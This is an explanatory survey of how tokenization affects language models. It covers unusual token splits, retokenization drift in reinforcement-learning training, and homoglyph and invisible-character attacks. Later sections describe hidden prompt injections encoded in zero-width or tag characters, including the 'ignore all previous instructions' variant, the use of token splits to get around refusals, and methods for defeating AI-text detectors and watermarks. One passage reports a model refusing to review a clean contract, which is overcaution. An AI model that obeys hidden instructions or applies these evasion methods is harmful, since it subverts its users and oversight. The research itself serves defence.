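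ByteSampler can also generate a whole text one byte at a time. At each step, it adds up the probabilities of all sequences that share the same next byte, then picks a byte. This lets developers combine models with different tokenizers, but it is much slower. English text in the study averaged about 4.5 characters per token, so generating it byte by byte takes four or five times as many steps. Fixing the end of a prompt requires this calculation only once.

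### Who runs into these problems?

People who use a hosted chat model rarely encounter the unfinished-token problem, because control tokens close the user's message and open the reply, so the model starts a new turn instead of continuing the user's last word. But chat does not change how numbers and strings are split into tokens, so long sums and string manipulations can still go wrong, especially if the model answers without reasoning or running code.

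Developers who build autocomplete or other completion tools have to handle prompt endings themselves. Token healing isn't available everywhere because it needs close access to the model. Guidance's *Token healing* page lists support for only two backends, both of which run models on the developer's own machines.

Unfinished tokens may also become more common in English. Some newer tokenizers have "superword" tokens that span several words, and Motif 3's tokenizer allows tokens to continue across spaces. With such a tokenizer, a prompt that ends with a complete English word can still stop in the middle of a token.

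## What changes when the same text is split into different tokens?

Llama 3's tokenizer always turns "penguin" into [p, enguin], but the model can also receive the word as [peng, uin]. Unlike a typo or a paraphrase, this swap changes only the token numbers and not the text, so any change in the model's answer must come from the tokenization. Models handle such non-canonical tokenizations fairly well, especially in English and after post-training. They also occasionally generate them, which matters most when developers train a model on its own output.

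### Reading unusual splits

Zheng and colleagues tested three post-trained open models on 20 benchmarks. In one condition, they randomly split the usual tokens into smaller ones. In another, they made every character a separate token. The table shows how much of its normal score each model kept, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
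| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The study's headline figures, 93.4% and 90.8%, are for the most robust of the three models. The percentages also somewhat overstate the models' robustness, because 11 of the 20 benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, on which guessing alone earns points. On ARC-Easy, a science test with mostly four-option questions, OLMo 2 scored 85.4% with its usual tokens and 36.4% with single characters. It kept 43% of its original score, but guessing would score about 25%. Its margin over guessing fell from 60.4 points to 11.4, so it kept only 19% of that margin.

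For some tasks, an unusual split works better than the canonical one. Zheng and colleagues built four such tasks for Llama 3.1 8B. They split the text into single characters for the first three and grouped digits from the right for the fourth, an arithmetic task, as described in the previous section.

| Task | Usual tokens | New tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a word | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Find words whose initials spell a given acronym | 49.7% | 57.4% |
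| Choose the right description of some code | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Add or subtract 10-digit numbers | 36.5% | 70.2% |

The counting result helps settle how much of the "strawberry" problem comes from tokens. Only the words' tokens changed, so the 7-point gain directly measures the effect of tokenization. Yet the model still miscounted more than a quarter of the time when every letter had its own token. Either most of its errors had another cause, or the unfamiliar input created new errors while it removed old ones.

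Splitting text into single characters doesn't help with every spelling task either. On CUTE, a benchmark of how well models understand the make-up of their tokens, the split lowered Llama's score by 15.3 points and lowered the other two models' scores as well. The gains in the table come from one model and from tasks the researchers designed to benefit from the change.

### Why post-training makes models more robust

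Base models, which have only learned to continue text, handle unusual splits much worse. Zheng and colleagues gave the base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 instructions that were split into single characters. At most 31.7% of the words in the output were among the 10,000 most common English words. One base model answered a request for a recipe with "I aam glade tio hear", which is garbled but relevant.

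Most of the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training in which a model learns from example instructions and responses. To find out what matters in this stage, the researchers fine-tuned a small Llama base model in several ways. After normal fine-tuning, 78.6% of the model's output words were common English words. The share fell to 7.0% when they ran each instruction and response together with no boundary marked between them. It was only 18.1% when they cut ordinary responses in two and labelled the halves as instruction and response, so marking a boundary wasn't enough by itself. Plain "Question:" and "Answer:" labels worked about as well as the usual chat format.

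One proposed explanation is that models treat unusual splits as misspellings. A base model continues a text in the same style, so it imitates the apparent mistakes, while a post-trained model has learned to answer fluently even when the user writes badly.

Two tests on Llama 3.1 8B support this. When asked to repeat an oddly split word and correct any typos, the base model succeeded 90.8% of the time and the post-trained model 92.0%, so both recognized the words. In the second test, the models were shown a misspelled word and a correctly spelled word with an unusual split, and had to pick the misspelled one. The base model scored 48.2% and the post-trained model 55.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This result is weaker evidence, because a model that is bad at spotting misspellings would score about the same.

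In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) found that part of the robustness develops earlier. They followed OLMo 2 7B through training and compared its internal values for the same prompt under different splits. The differences shrank during pre-training in every layer they examined except the last. The model also solved more and more programming problems from oddly split prompts, with a sharp jump at supervised fine-tuning. However, its results with ordinary prompts rose at the same stages, so much of the improvement may reflect better programming ability. Pre-training seems to teach a model to recognize oddly split words, and post-training to respond to them normally.

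The remaining differences are large enough to change answers. When Jain and colleagues gave a model the same problem split in several ways, it sometimes wrote different programs, even though it always chose the most probable next token. Some of these programs solved problems that repeated sampling from the canonical prompt had not, although the unusual splits tended to lower performance on easy problems.

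### Rebuilding words from letters

A model that receives "g", "a" and "s" as three tokens could work with the letters directly, or it could first put the word back together. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, found evidence of the latter. They gave three models questions as single characters and compared the hidden state h at each position with every row of the embedding table. If the row for "gas" was among the five best matches anywhere in the question, they counted the token as recovered in that layer. The recovery score is

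R = (distinct canonical tokens recovered) / (distinct canonical tokens in the text).

If a question normally has five distinct tokens and four of them appear, R is 80%. The table gives each model's best layer on ARC-Easy.

| Model | Accuracy, usual tokens | Change with single characters | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8% | −3.5 points | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.6% | −2.3 points | 53.8% |
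| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.6% | −35.8 points | 69.9% |

The recovery score alone doesn't predict how much accuracy a model loses. Llama recovered more words than Qwen but lost far more accuracy. Timing may explain part of this, since Llama recovered only about a quarter of the words in its early layers and most of the rest much later. Within a model family, models that recovered more words in the early layers tended to lose less accuracy. Yang and colleagues couldn't explain the differences between families.

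Finding a word in the hidden states doesn't prove that the model uses it. The researchers therefore removed it. They took the direction w that represents the word in the output embedding table and subtracted the part of h that lies along it:

h ← h − (h · w)w.

When w has length 1, the formula removes exactly the part of h that lies along w. For example, if h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The formula was applied only at the positions of the word's letters, from a chosen layer to the end of the network.

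Accuracy fell substantially when the removal started in the early layers and hardly changed when it started late. In Llama, removing the few words rebuilt early caused much of the drop. This suggests that the model needs the rebuilt words early on and has already used them by the later layers. But starting early also alters more layers, which could account for some of the difference.

Yang and colleagues also tested how the models combine letters into words. They blocked attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions, between letters of the same canonical token and left all other attention intact. Blocking it in the first five layers lowered the recovery score in all three models. Accuracy also dropped when the block began in the early layers, which again suggests that the models assemble letters into words at an early step.

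Larger models generally handled the split text better. When ARC-Easy was split into single characters, Qwen2.5 lost 24.5 points at 1.5 billion weights, 6.7 at 3 billion and 2.3 at 7 billion. But size isn't sufficient, since Mistral 7B lost 58.4 points and fell to 25.1%, about the level of guessing. Long tokens were also harder to rebuild. Qwen2.5 7B's recovery score was 86% for two-letter tokens and 39% for those with five or more letters.

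### Robustness depends on the language

The results above are for English, which makes up a large share of most vocabularies and training sets. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) tested three models on six tasks in 27 languages. The table shows what share of its normal score each model lost on average.

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
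|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

In Zheng and colleagues' English tests, Llama 3.1 8B lost about 12% with random splits, half as much as here. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks, but the results for individual languages also suggest that English is less affected. With very fine splits, Qwen's accuracy stayed close to normal in English but fell more in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian.

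Ghosh and Jyothi link these differences to fragmentation, the average number of tokens per word under the canonical tokenization. They fitted a statistical model that predicts whether a language model will answer a question correctly under an unusual split, controlling for whether it did so under the canonical one. For English, the coefficient for fragmentation was −1.11, which means that one more token per word reduces the odds of a correct answer to about a third. Words that are normally split into more tokens seem to be harder to recognize when the split changes.

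Unusual splits usually contain more tokens than canonical ones, and the extra length could itself cause errors. To check this, Ghosh and Jyothi repeated one task using only splits whose length was within 5% of the canonical length. Most of the performance loss remained, so the position of the boundaries matters too.

The main comparison leaves out nine languages, including Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. Qwen's tokenizer already breaks their text into little more than single characters, so there is hardly any finer split to test. This is a reasonable choice, but the averages therefore omit some of the languages that tokenizers handle worst.

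The ranking of languages also depends on the task. In another test, which used the models' hidden states to match sentences with their translations, the widely used European languages started with the best scores and lost the most. Chinese, Japanese and Korean held up better than most, and Thai was the most sensitive.

### Unusual splits in a model's own output

Software normally runs a user's text through the tokenizer, so the model receives the canonical tokens. Attackers can bypass this step and may use unusual splits to get around a model's refusals. Modifying a tokenizer after training also changes how it splits familiar text. Models can produce unusual splits themselves, because they aren't constrained to generate canonical tokens.

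A model is unlikely to depart from the canonical tokenization at any one step. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) reports that the canonical tokenization is in practice the most probable one and accounts for nearly all of a text's probability. But the risk grows with the length of the answer. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) proves that once a sequence is non-canonical, adding more tokens can't make it canonical again. If each token had a 0.01% chance of breaking the canonical sequence, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be non-canonical about 10% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about 63% of the time. Where users pay by the token, the same text can therefore have different prices. *FragToken* (2026) examines how splitting text into more tokens can raise costs.

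*Say Anything but This* describes a more surprising effect. Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee took news articles of 100 to 600 words, put 5% of the words in brackets (leaving out common words such as "the") and asked models to replace only those words. Across more than 11,000 replacements, they sorted the results into three groups:

- The model wrote a different word.
- It wrote the same word with the same token numbers.
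- It wrote the same word with different token numbers, which the paper calls a phantom edit.

In one phantom edit, a model that should have replaced "unbelievable", token 66917, wrote the same word again as "un", "bel" and "ievable", tokens 602, 8145 and 179086. In other examples, models split "HIV" into "H" and "IV" or separated the "s" from "rights". The paper calls the rate of phantom edits "non-trivial" and reports them in Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models of every size tested, from 270 million to 30 billion weights. Larger models did not reliably do better.

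Most phantom edits were less dramatic than the "unbelievable" example. In Gemma 3 4B, 72.2% of them swapped one token for another, typically between versions of the same word with and without a leading space. About 19.7% used more tokens than the original, and only 2.3% used fewer.

The paper concludes that the models mistake a change of token numbers for a change of word. The brackets may explain many cases more simply, as ordinary failures to follow the instruction. A word directly after an opening bracket has no space in front of it, but the same word without brackets usually does. A model that copies the word while dropping or keeping the brackets could therefore produce a different token number. It could also produce a different number of tokens, as with "strawberry", which GPT-4's tokenizer encodes as one token after a space and as three without it.

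The researchers also blocked the token IDs that had appeared in phantom edits. The rate of phantom edits fell to between about 0% and 5%, and most models replaced more words. They take this as evidence that the models could already do the task. But blocking the tokens that spell the original word makes it harder to write that word for any reason, so the result is consistent with both explanations. A test that marks the words without changing the spaces around them would distinguish between the two.

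### Retokenization drift

A person who reads an answer doesn't notice unusual tokens, but a training program may. In reinforcement learning, a model generates an answer, a program scores it, and training makes the tokens of good answers more probable. In a simple version, training increases

A × Σₜ log p(zₜ | x, z₁, …, zₜ₋₁),

where x is the prompt, z₁, z₂ and so on are the answer's tokens, and A is positive for answers that scored above average and negative for those below it. The calculation assumes that the model actually generated these tokens. If the software saves only the text and tokenizes it again for training, that may no longer be true.

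vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*, a post about a widely used program for running models, gives the example of a model that writes "HAVING" as "H" and "AVING". The tokenizer later turns the text into "HAV" and "ING". Training then raises or lowers the probability of "HAV", a token the model never chose. The post names three sources of such retokenization drift:

- The model writes a non-canonical tokenization, as in the "HAVING" example.
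- Software reads a tool call, a structured request to run a program, and writes it out again with different spacing. Some software also repairs errors in the call, so training never discourages them.
- Programs use different chat templates, the rules for combining messages into one text with control tokens between them.

Tokens can also change because the text itself changes. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026) shows that rewriting a tool call can add a space after every colon and comma, which changes its tokens but not its meaning. Chat templates can also format the same message differently as a conversation grows. Qwen3's default template, for example, deletes the model's earlier reasoning when a new user message arrives.

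AI agents are especially prone to drift because they call a model many times during a task and often rebuild the whole conversation as text before each call. Drift also means that training them takes more compute. If every prompt begins with exactly the tokens of the previous prompt and answer, the trainer can process the whole task as one sequence. Otherwise, it may have to process each call separately and repeat the shared beginning. For programming tasks with 30 to 50 calls, LMSYS estimates the difference is about tenfold.

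### Passing the token numbers through

The usual remedy is to keep the token numbers that the model generated. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) gives the rule as "never re-encode tokens you've decoded." The software stores the conversation as a list of token numbers. It decodes the model's answer to find any tool calls, but never tokenizes that text again. When a tool returns a result, the software tokenizes only the new message and adds its numbers to the list.

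For this to work, adding a tool result must not change how the template formats earlier messages. Hugging Face checked 19 model families, and all but Qwen3 passed. Qwen3's template drops an empty reasoning block when a tool result follows, which a one-line change fixes. vLLM now has an option to return token numbers along with the text. Training systems such as NVIDIA's, described in *ProRL Agent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), pass these numbers through from start to finish.

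Storing the token IDs is not enough if the agent's software still sends text. In *Agent Lightning v1.0*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out an easy mistake. Suppose a model writes [h, aving], and the agent sends the text back in its next prompt, where it becomes [hav, ing] and the model's next answer depends on it. Some training systems put the stored [h, aving] back into the prompt so that the sequences join up. This restores the first answer's original tokens but gives the second answer a context that the model never received.

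He and colleagues instead join two calls only if their tokens already match, and otherwise start a new training sequence. This is always correct but repeats some computation. In their training runs with a coding agent, 36% of tasks remained a single sequence, and the average task produced 2.4 sequences. Retokenization was only one reason for the splits, since agents also start helper agents and replace long histories with summaries.

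Replacing earlier text with a summary causes problems even for software that stores every token, because the old tokens are no longer in the prompt. Hugging Face suggests treating everything up to the last such rewrite as a fixed prompt and training only on what follows. In a long task with frequent summaries, that may leave a few hundred tokens to train on out of tens of thousands.

### How much does drift affect training?

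Engineers have warned that drift makes training unstable, and Hugging Face says that it leaves the training signal "completely unreliable". Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured the effect for changes that leave the text intact. Starting from one copy of a model, they calculated a training update from a batch of answers, then repeated the calculation after splitting some tokens in two. The text and the scores stayed the same. They measured the distance between the two updates, Δ₁ and Δ₂, relative to their average length:

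c = ‖Δ₁ − Δ₂‖ / (½(‖Δ₁‖ + ‖Δ₂‖)).

For comparison, they calculated c for updates from two different batches of answers. The ratio R is the average c for split tokens divided by the average c for different batches. If R is 1, splitting the tokens changes the update as much as using a different batch would.

For a small Qwen model learning three-digit addition, R was 0.475 when 3% of tokens were split, 0.556 when one token in each answer was split (about 4% of tokens), and 0.945 when about a third were split. Splitting a token near the start of an answer changed the update 1.65 times as much as splitting one near the end. The changes also pointed partly in the same direction from batch to batch, so they might build up over many updates instead of cancelling out.

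One might hope to correct for this by giving some tokens more weight in training. Dong and Qin prove that this fails in a simplified model with four possible texts, aa, ab, ba and bb. One version of the model has a token for each whole text, and the other writes one letter at a time. Suppose both train on the text ab. In the whole-text version, an update with weight λ changes the ratio of the two texts that begin with b by

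Δ log (p(ba) / p(bb)) = λ(p(bb) − p(ba)).

If p(ba) is 0.3, p(bb) is 0.1 and λ is 0.5, the right-hand side is −0.1, and the ratio falls from 3 to about 2.7. In the letter-by-letter version, the ratio depends only on the probabilities of the letters after b. Training on ab doesn't change those probabilities, so the ratio stays at 3 whatever the weights. Unless p(ba) and p(bb) are equal, the two versions can agree only if neither is updated. Real networks share weights between these cases, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly. However, none of the five training formulas tested on real models removed the effect.

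Real drift is far rarer than the drift in these experiments. Dong and Qin had four models generate answers, then decoded the answers into text and tokenized it again. The tokens changed in 5.2% of answers in the worst case and in under 0.4% in most cases. Changed tokens never made up more than 0.08% of the total, compared with at least 3% in the experiments. Most of the real changes also merged tokens that the model had generated separately, whereas the experiments split tokens.

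Even splitting a much larger share of the tokens had no clear effect on the final result. In each of 18 pairs of models trained on school mathematics problems, one model used the original tokens and the other had 10% of its tokens split. The model with the original tokens finished ahead in 14 pairs. Its average lead was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8, so the true average could be zero.

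Dong and Qin's preregistered plan was to drop pairs in which the model with the original tokens scored below 10%. Doing so removes two pairs and raises the lead to 2.9 points, with an interval from 1.0 to 4.6. They give more weight to the result for all pairs because the rule discards cases in which the original tokens did badly. Chance plays a large part in both results. When both models in a pair used the original tokens and differed only in the order of their training data, the gaps between their scores had a standard deviation of 9.9 points.

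These results don't support the strongest warnings about drift that leaves the text unchanged. But they come from short mathematical answers, and the training runs reused a fixed set of answers instead of generating new ones as the model improved. They also don't cover drift from templates and tool calls. In the cases that Dong and Qin constructed, rewriting a tool call changed the text all nine times, and reapplying a chat template changed it in four of six. Agents are most likely to produce these kinds of changes, but nobody seems to have measured how much they alter a training update.

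## How do look-alike and invisible characters change what a model reads?

Unlike the unusual splits in the previous section, look-alike and invisible characters change the text itself. If someone replaces a letter with a look-alike from another alphabet, or adds characters that take up no space on the screen, the tokenizer produces different numbers for what looks like the same sentence. Strong language models usually still understand the altered text, but simpler systems, such as detectors of AI-written text, often fail. Some invisible characters can also carry a message that the model can read but people can't see.

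### One letter from another alphabet

The Latin a and the Cyrillic а, which Russian and several other languages use, look identical in most fonts, but computers store them differently. In hexadecimal (base-16) notation, the Latin letter is the single byte 61 and the Cyrillic letter is the two bytes D0 B0. GPT-2's tokenizer treats the word "cat" as follows.

| Word | Bytes | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
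| cat, with a Latin a | 63 61 74 | cat |
| cаt, with a Cyrillic а | 63 D0 B0 74 | c, а, t |

The token "cat" stands only for the bytes 63 61 74, so the tokenizer can't use it when the "a" is replaced by the Cyrillic look-alike, whose bytes are D0 B0. The tokenizer has a merge rule that joins D0 to B0, but none that joins the result to a Latin "c" or "t". The model therefore receives three tokens, and it learned the middle one mostly from text in other languages.

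A homoglyph is a character that looks like another but has a different Unicode number. *SilverSpeak* (Creo and Pudasaini, 2024) points out that the text used to build tokenizers seldom mixes alphabets within a word, so a word with a homoglyph usually breaks into smaller tokens. In one of its examples, changing 10% of the characters changed 70% of the tokenization. Some tokens may contain only part of a letter. *Writing-System-Level Tokenizer Adaptation for Byte-Level BPE* (2026) describes a vocabulary in which a space and the byte D0 form one token and B0 is another, so a Cyrillic а (bytes D0 B0) at the start of a word can be split between two tokens.

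Readers don't notice the difference because fonts commonly draw both letters the same way. Unicode has good reason to keep such letters separate. For example, the capital Latin H and the capital Cyrillic Н look alike, but their lowercase forms are h and н.

### Broken words and hidden messages

Homoglyphs are one of several kinds of character that make the screen and the model's input disagree.

| Kind | What a reader sees | What the model receives |
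|---|---|---|
| Homoglyph | An ordinary letter | A different letter, usually with extra tokens |
| Zero-width character | Nothing | An extra character, often in the middle of a word |
| Direction control | Characters in one order | The same characters in another order |
| Tag character | Nothing | An invisible counterpart of a keyboard character |

Direction control characters exist because documents often mix English with Hebrew or Arabic, which run from right to left. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the screen shows a request to send money to account 1234, but the stored digits are 4321 and a control character reverses them for display. A translation system ignored the control character and wrote 4321 in its French version.

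Homoglyphs and single zero-width characters mainly break up words. Tag characters can spell out whole sentences that readers can't see, and so can long runs of zero-width characters if their pattern encodes text. The tokenizer treats all these characters as ordinary text, unlike the control tokens that separate the speakers in a chat.

### Early attacks on translation and moderation

Boucher and colleagues tested these tricks on five open-source models and three commercial services. The tasks were translation, detecting abusive comments, judging whether one sentence contradicts another, finding names in text, and classifying emotions. Besides homoglyphs, zero-width characters and direction controls, they used backspace characters, which hide an inserted letter from the reader but leave it in the model's input.

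For each sentence, a search program tried different places for up to five changes and kept the placements that did the most damage. The program needed only the system's output. One change often lowered performance significantly, and three made most models useless. IBM's detector of abusive comments rated "You are a coward and a fool" 96.8% toxic, but only 8.2% after the researchers hid a few extra letters in it.

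The researchers could also often force a particular answer. With five changes, they succeeded in up to 90.2% of attempts on the name finder, 79.2% on the emotion classifier and 80.0% on the contradiction task. The last figure is inflated because one of the three target answers was always the correct one, so about a third of attempts would have succeeded without any changes.

Many of these systems replaced any character outside their vocabulary with a single "unknown" token, which erased it. Byte-based tokenizers don't do this, and if the bytes reach the model, it can learn what a Cyrillic а inside an English word probably means. Invisible characters had no effect on three of the models, perhaps because their tokenizers discarded them.

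### Can newer models still be fooled?

*The new DDoS*, by the blogger paultendo, describes a test of homoglyphs (look-alike characters) on two contracts and a set of medical instructions. Some substitutions targeted words such as "not" and "without", because skipping them reverses a clause's meaning. The two strongest models tested, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, interpreted all of these words correctly in every run. Both still understood the key clause when 57% of a contract's lowercase letters were replaced, but the replacements increased its length from 881 to 4,567 tokens for GPT-5.2. Anyone who pays by the token would therefore pay about five times as much to process it.

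These results fit the robustness to unusual splits described in the previous section, but the documents made the task fairly easy. In a contract, the missing word in "Shall ___ be limited to the total fees paid" is easy to guess, while a missing number or name is much harder to infer from context. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular models recognize many homoglyphs, but that most of the models failed to recognize one version of the digit 7 that people read easily. The researchers looked for characters that cause failures, so the result shows that such characters exist, but not that they are common.

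Smaller, specialized models can fail almost completely. The blogger's companion post, *Your LLM reads Unicode codepoints, not glyphs. That's an attack surface*, cites a 2026 study by Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov on automated trading. When they put Cyrillic letters into news headlines, FinBERT, a language model for financial text, failed to match 99.1% of the headlines to the right company's shares.

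Even when a model reads altered text correctly, it may not warn the user about the alteration. GPT-5.2 never mentioned the strange characters when it reviewed the altered contracts, although it listed them all when the blogger asked about tampering. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised the issue unprompted in four of five runs on the contract with altered "not"s. If the model doesn't warn anyone, the characters stay in the document, where a search for "liability" may miss the clause and a screen reader may garble "not". However, Sonnet refused to review even a clean contract if the file also contained blocks of homoglyph gibberish, which a web page can easily hide from human readers.

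### Instructions that only the model can see

A model that reads invisible characters might also follow instructions written in them. Graves (2026) tested this in *Reverse CAPTCHA* by hiding an instruction in trivia questions. Each visible question had one correct answer, and the hidden text told the model to reply with a different word. Graves encoded the hidden text in either zero-width characters or tag characters, and graded 8,308 outputs from five models. The models could run Python code in half of the conditions.

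The table gives the share of outputs that contained only the hidden answer. The last two columns combine the runs with and without code.

| Model | Without code | With code | Zero-width encoding | Tag encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% | 18.2% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
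| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% | 20.6% | 0.1% |

Models are much better at reading hidden characters when they can run code, because a short program can convert the characters back into letters exactly. Without code, a model has to work out the message from long sequences of rare tokens.

However, the high rates depend on hints that most attackers couldn't give. Three quarters of the prompts with hidden text also contained a hint that either named the invisible characters or explained in full how to decode them. With hints and code, the most susceptible models followed the hidden instruction 98% to 100% of the time. With code but no hint, the rate was 0% to 11%, and with neither it was at most 1.1%. An attacker who controls only a web page or an email normally can't give a hint. The risk grows if the attacker can also write part of the model's instructions, such as the description of a software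 tool it uses.

Graves concludes that OpenAI's models tend to decode zero-width characters and Anthropic's tend to decode tags. GPT-5.2 fits this pattern well. With code and a hint, it followed about 70% of the zero-width instructions and almost none of the tag instructions, while Opus followed all of the tag instructions. Haiku doesn't fit, since it followed slightly more instructions encoded in zero-width characters than in tags.

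Graves suggests that differences between tokenizers may explain the pattern, but he didn't examine their vocabularies. OpenAI's public tokenizers are byte-based, so they wouldn't by themselves keep tag characters from reaching GPT-5.2. A filter that removes these characters before the model runs would produce the same near-zero result.

Graves reports that Sonnet followed 59.6% of the hidden instructions that began by telling it to ignore all previous instructions, compared with 43.7% of the politer ones. Extra help with decoding could explain the whole difference, because every prompt of the first kind included the full decoding rules, while the average for the second kind also covers prompts with partial hints or none.

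### Why detectors of AI text fail

Schools and publishers use detectors to judge whether a person or a model wrote a text. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) replaced letters in AI-written texts with look-alike characters, called homoglyphs, and ran the altered texts through a detector based on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019.

| Characters replaced | AI texts still detected |
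|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 5% | 87% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 20% | 59% |
| 30% | 59% |

Both the detector and the texts are dated. Most of the AI-written text came from Bloomz, an early open model. The detector also labelled 76.3% of human-written research abstracts as AI text, so its perfect score before the attack overstates how well it could tell the two apart. The attack dates back to at least 2020, when *Attacking Neural Text Detectors* reported that replacing every "e" and "a" cut the share of AI texts a RoBERTa detector caught to 0.26%.

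Creo and Pudasaini tested seven detectors of different kinds and measured the correlation between their classifications and the correct labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.17 when they replaced 5% of the characters with homoglyphs, and to −0.01 when they replaced every letter that has one.

Detectors fail in different ways. Many of them measure perplexity, which describes how surprising a language model finds a text:

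perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ)).

Here N is the number of tokens and p(tᵢ) is the probability the model assigns to token tᵢ given the tokens before it. AI text tends to be predictable, so low perplexity counts as a sign of AI. If a text has four tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, its perplexity is 2. If a homoglyph splits one of them into three tokens with a probability of 0.01 each, the perplexity rises to about 14, and the text looks more like human writing.

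Watermark detectors depend on tokens even more directly. In the scheme that Creo and Pudasaini tested, the program that writes the text uses each token to choose a "green" list for the next one, then favours tokens from that list. The detector counts the green tokens, g, and computes

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

where T is the number of tokens and γ is the share that would be green by chance. With 200 tokens, γ = 0.5 and 150 green tokens, z is about 7, which is overwhelming evidence of a watermark. A homoglyph changes the tokens in its word and also the green list for the token that follows. With enough homoglyphs, the count drifts back towards 100 and z towards 0.

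Classifiers such as RoBERTa learn patterns directly from examples. When Creo and Pudasaini examined one such classifier, the altered texts formed a separate group, with human and AI writing mixed together.

### Human writers can trigger false alarms

Most studies alter only the AI text. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, also altered human text and tested nine public detectors, including several newer ones. They set each detector to flag about 1% of unaltered human texts, then kept that setting. The table shows the share of texts that six of the nine detectors flagged as AI.

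| Detector | AI, unaltered | AI, homoglyphs | Human, homoglyphs | AI, zero-width | Human, zero-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 74% | 16% | 0% | 80% | 62% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 69% | 8% | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| Lastde | 41% | 69% | 71% | 22% | 10% |
| Log-likelihood | 21% | 11% | 0% | 95% | 98% |
| RADAR | 24% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| RoBERTa | 23% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Adding homoglyphs makes the Lastde detector flag more AI text, but it then flags human text just as often. Zero-width characters have a similar effect on the log-likelihood detector, probably because the same invisible character repeated many times is easy to predict. Four tokens with a probability of 0.1 each have a perplexity of 10, but adding four invisible tokens with a probability of 0.9 each lowers it to about 3.3. This lower perplexity makes human writing look more like AI text.

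A detector that is more accurate on unaltered text can make more mistakes on text with invisible characters. Fast-DetectGPT separated unaltered human and machine texts more accurately with the larger Falcon models that its developers recommend than with GPT-Neo. But it also flagged 99.9% of human texts containing zero-width characters as machine-written, compared with 2% when it used GPT-Neo.

The zero-width test was extreme because it broke up every three-character sequence in the original text. A stray invisible character in copied text should do far less harm. The texts also date from 2024, and the study included no commercial detectors, which may clean their input first, so its results are weak evidence about the detectors a university would pay for.

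### Cleaning the text first

Unicode normalization, a set of standard rules that rewrite equivalent character sequences into one form, fixes only part of the problem. For example, é can be a single character or an e followed by a separate accent, and normalization makes the two the same. NFKC, a stronger version, also turns the wide Latin letters found in some Japanese text into ordinary ones. No version turns a Cyrillic а into a Latin a, because they are different letters. In Creanga and Dinu's test, 41% of the altered AI texts escaped detection both before and after NFKC.

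Creanga and Dinu used a table of confusable characters to make the replacement, and the share that escaped fell to 2%. Shill and Nandi's table had 47 pairs, mostly Cyrillic and Greek letters with their Latin doubles. It restored detection of homoglyph texts to between 86% and 104% of the original rate, depending on the detector. That recovery is partly due to the table's design, since Shill and Nandi built it around the characters that the attack used.

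The Unicode Consortium publishes a much longer list of 1,861 characters that resemble basic letters, digits or punctuation. Applying it changed 15% of the unaltered documents, compared with 3% for the short table, and four of the nine detectors then flagged more innocent writers. One cause is that the list can turn a look-alike of capital I into a lowercase l. The blogger paultendo found 793 look-alikes missing from the list. Many are Latin letters with small marks that vanish in certain fonts, and a check for mixed alphabets misses them because they are Latin.

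Replacing every Cyrillic look-alike would also corrupt genuine Russian text. The cleaning tool that paultendo maintains therefore changes only words that contain a Latin letter, so it leaves "Москва" (Moscow) unchanged. An attacker can get around this rule by writing an entire word in look-alikes. The tool has a stricter setting for documents that should contain only Latin letters.

Removing invisible characters is easier, and it restored every detector in Shill and Nandi's study to its original performance. But some of these characters are needed. Zero-width joiners join the parts of some emoji, such as families, and control how letters combine in several Indian scripts. Tag characters distinguish the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (Dilworth, 2026) cites a developer of message-hiding software who found that only the zero-width joiner and non-joiner were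 still usable after various platforms' blocks. These two are also among the hardest to ban, because ordinary writing needs them. Graves therefore recommends filtering the patterns that hidden messages use instead of removing every zero-width character.

Boucher and colleagues tried a more general approach. They rendered the text as an image and read it back with character-recognition software. This stopped every attack that used invisible characters, direction controls or backspaces, and most homoglyph attacks. It also lowered translation scores on unaltered text by 6.2%, because the software sometimes misread the image.

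### Who should do the cleaning?

The public tokenizers of OpenAI and recent Llama models apply no normalization, according to paultendo, and Anthropic hasn't published enough about Claude's tokenizer to tell whether it does. Skipping normalization preserves the original text exactly, which matters to someone editing a program or asking about the characters themselves.

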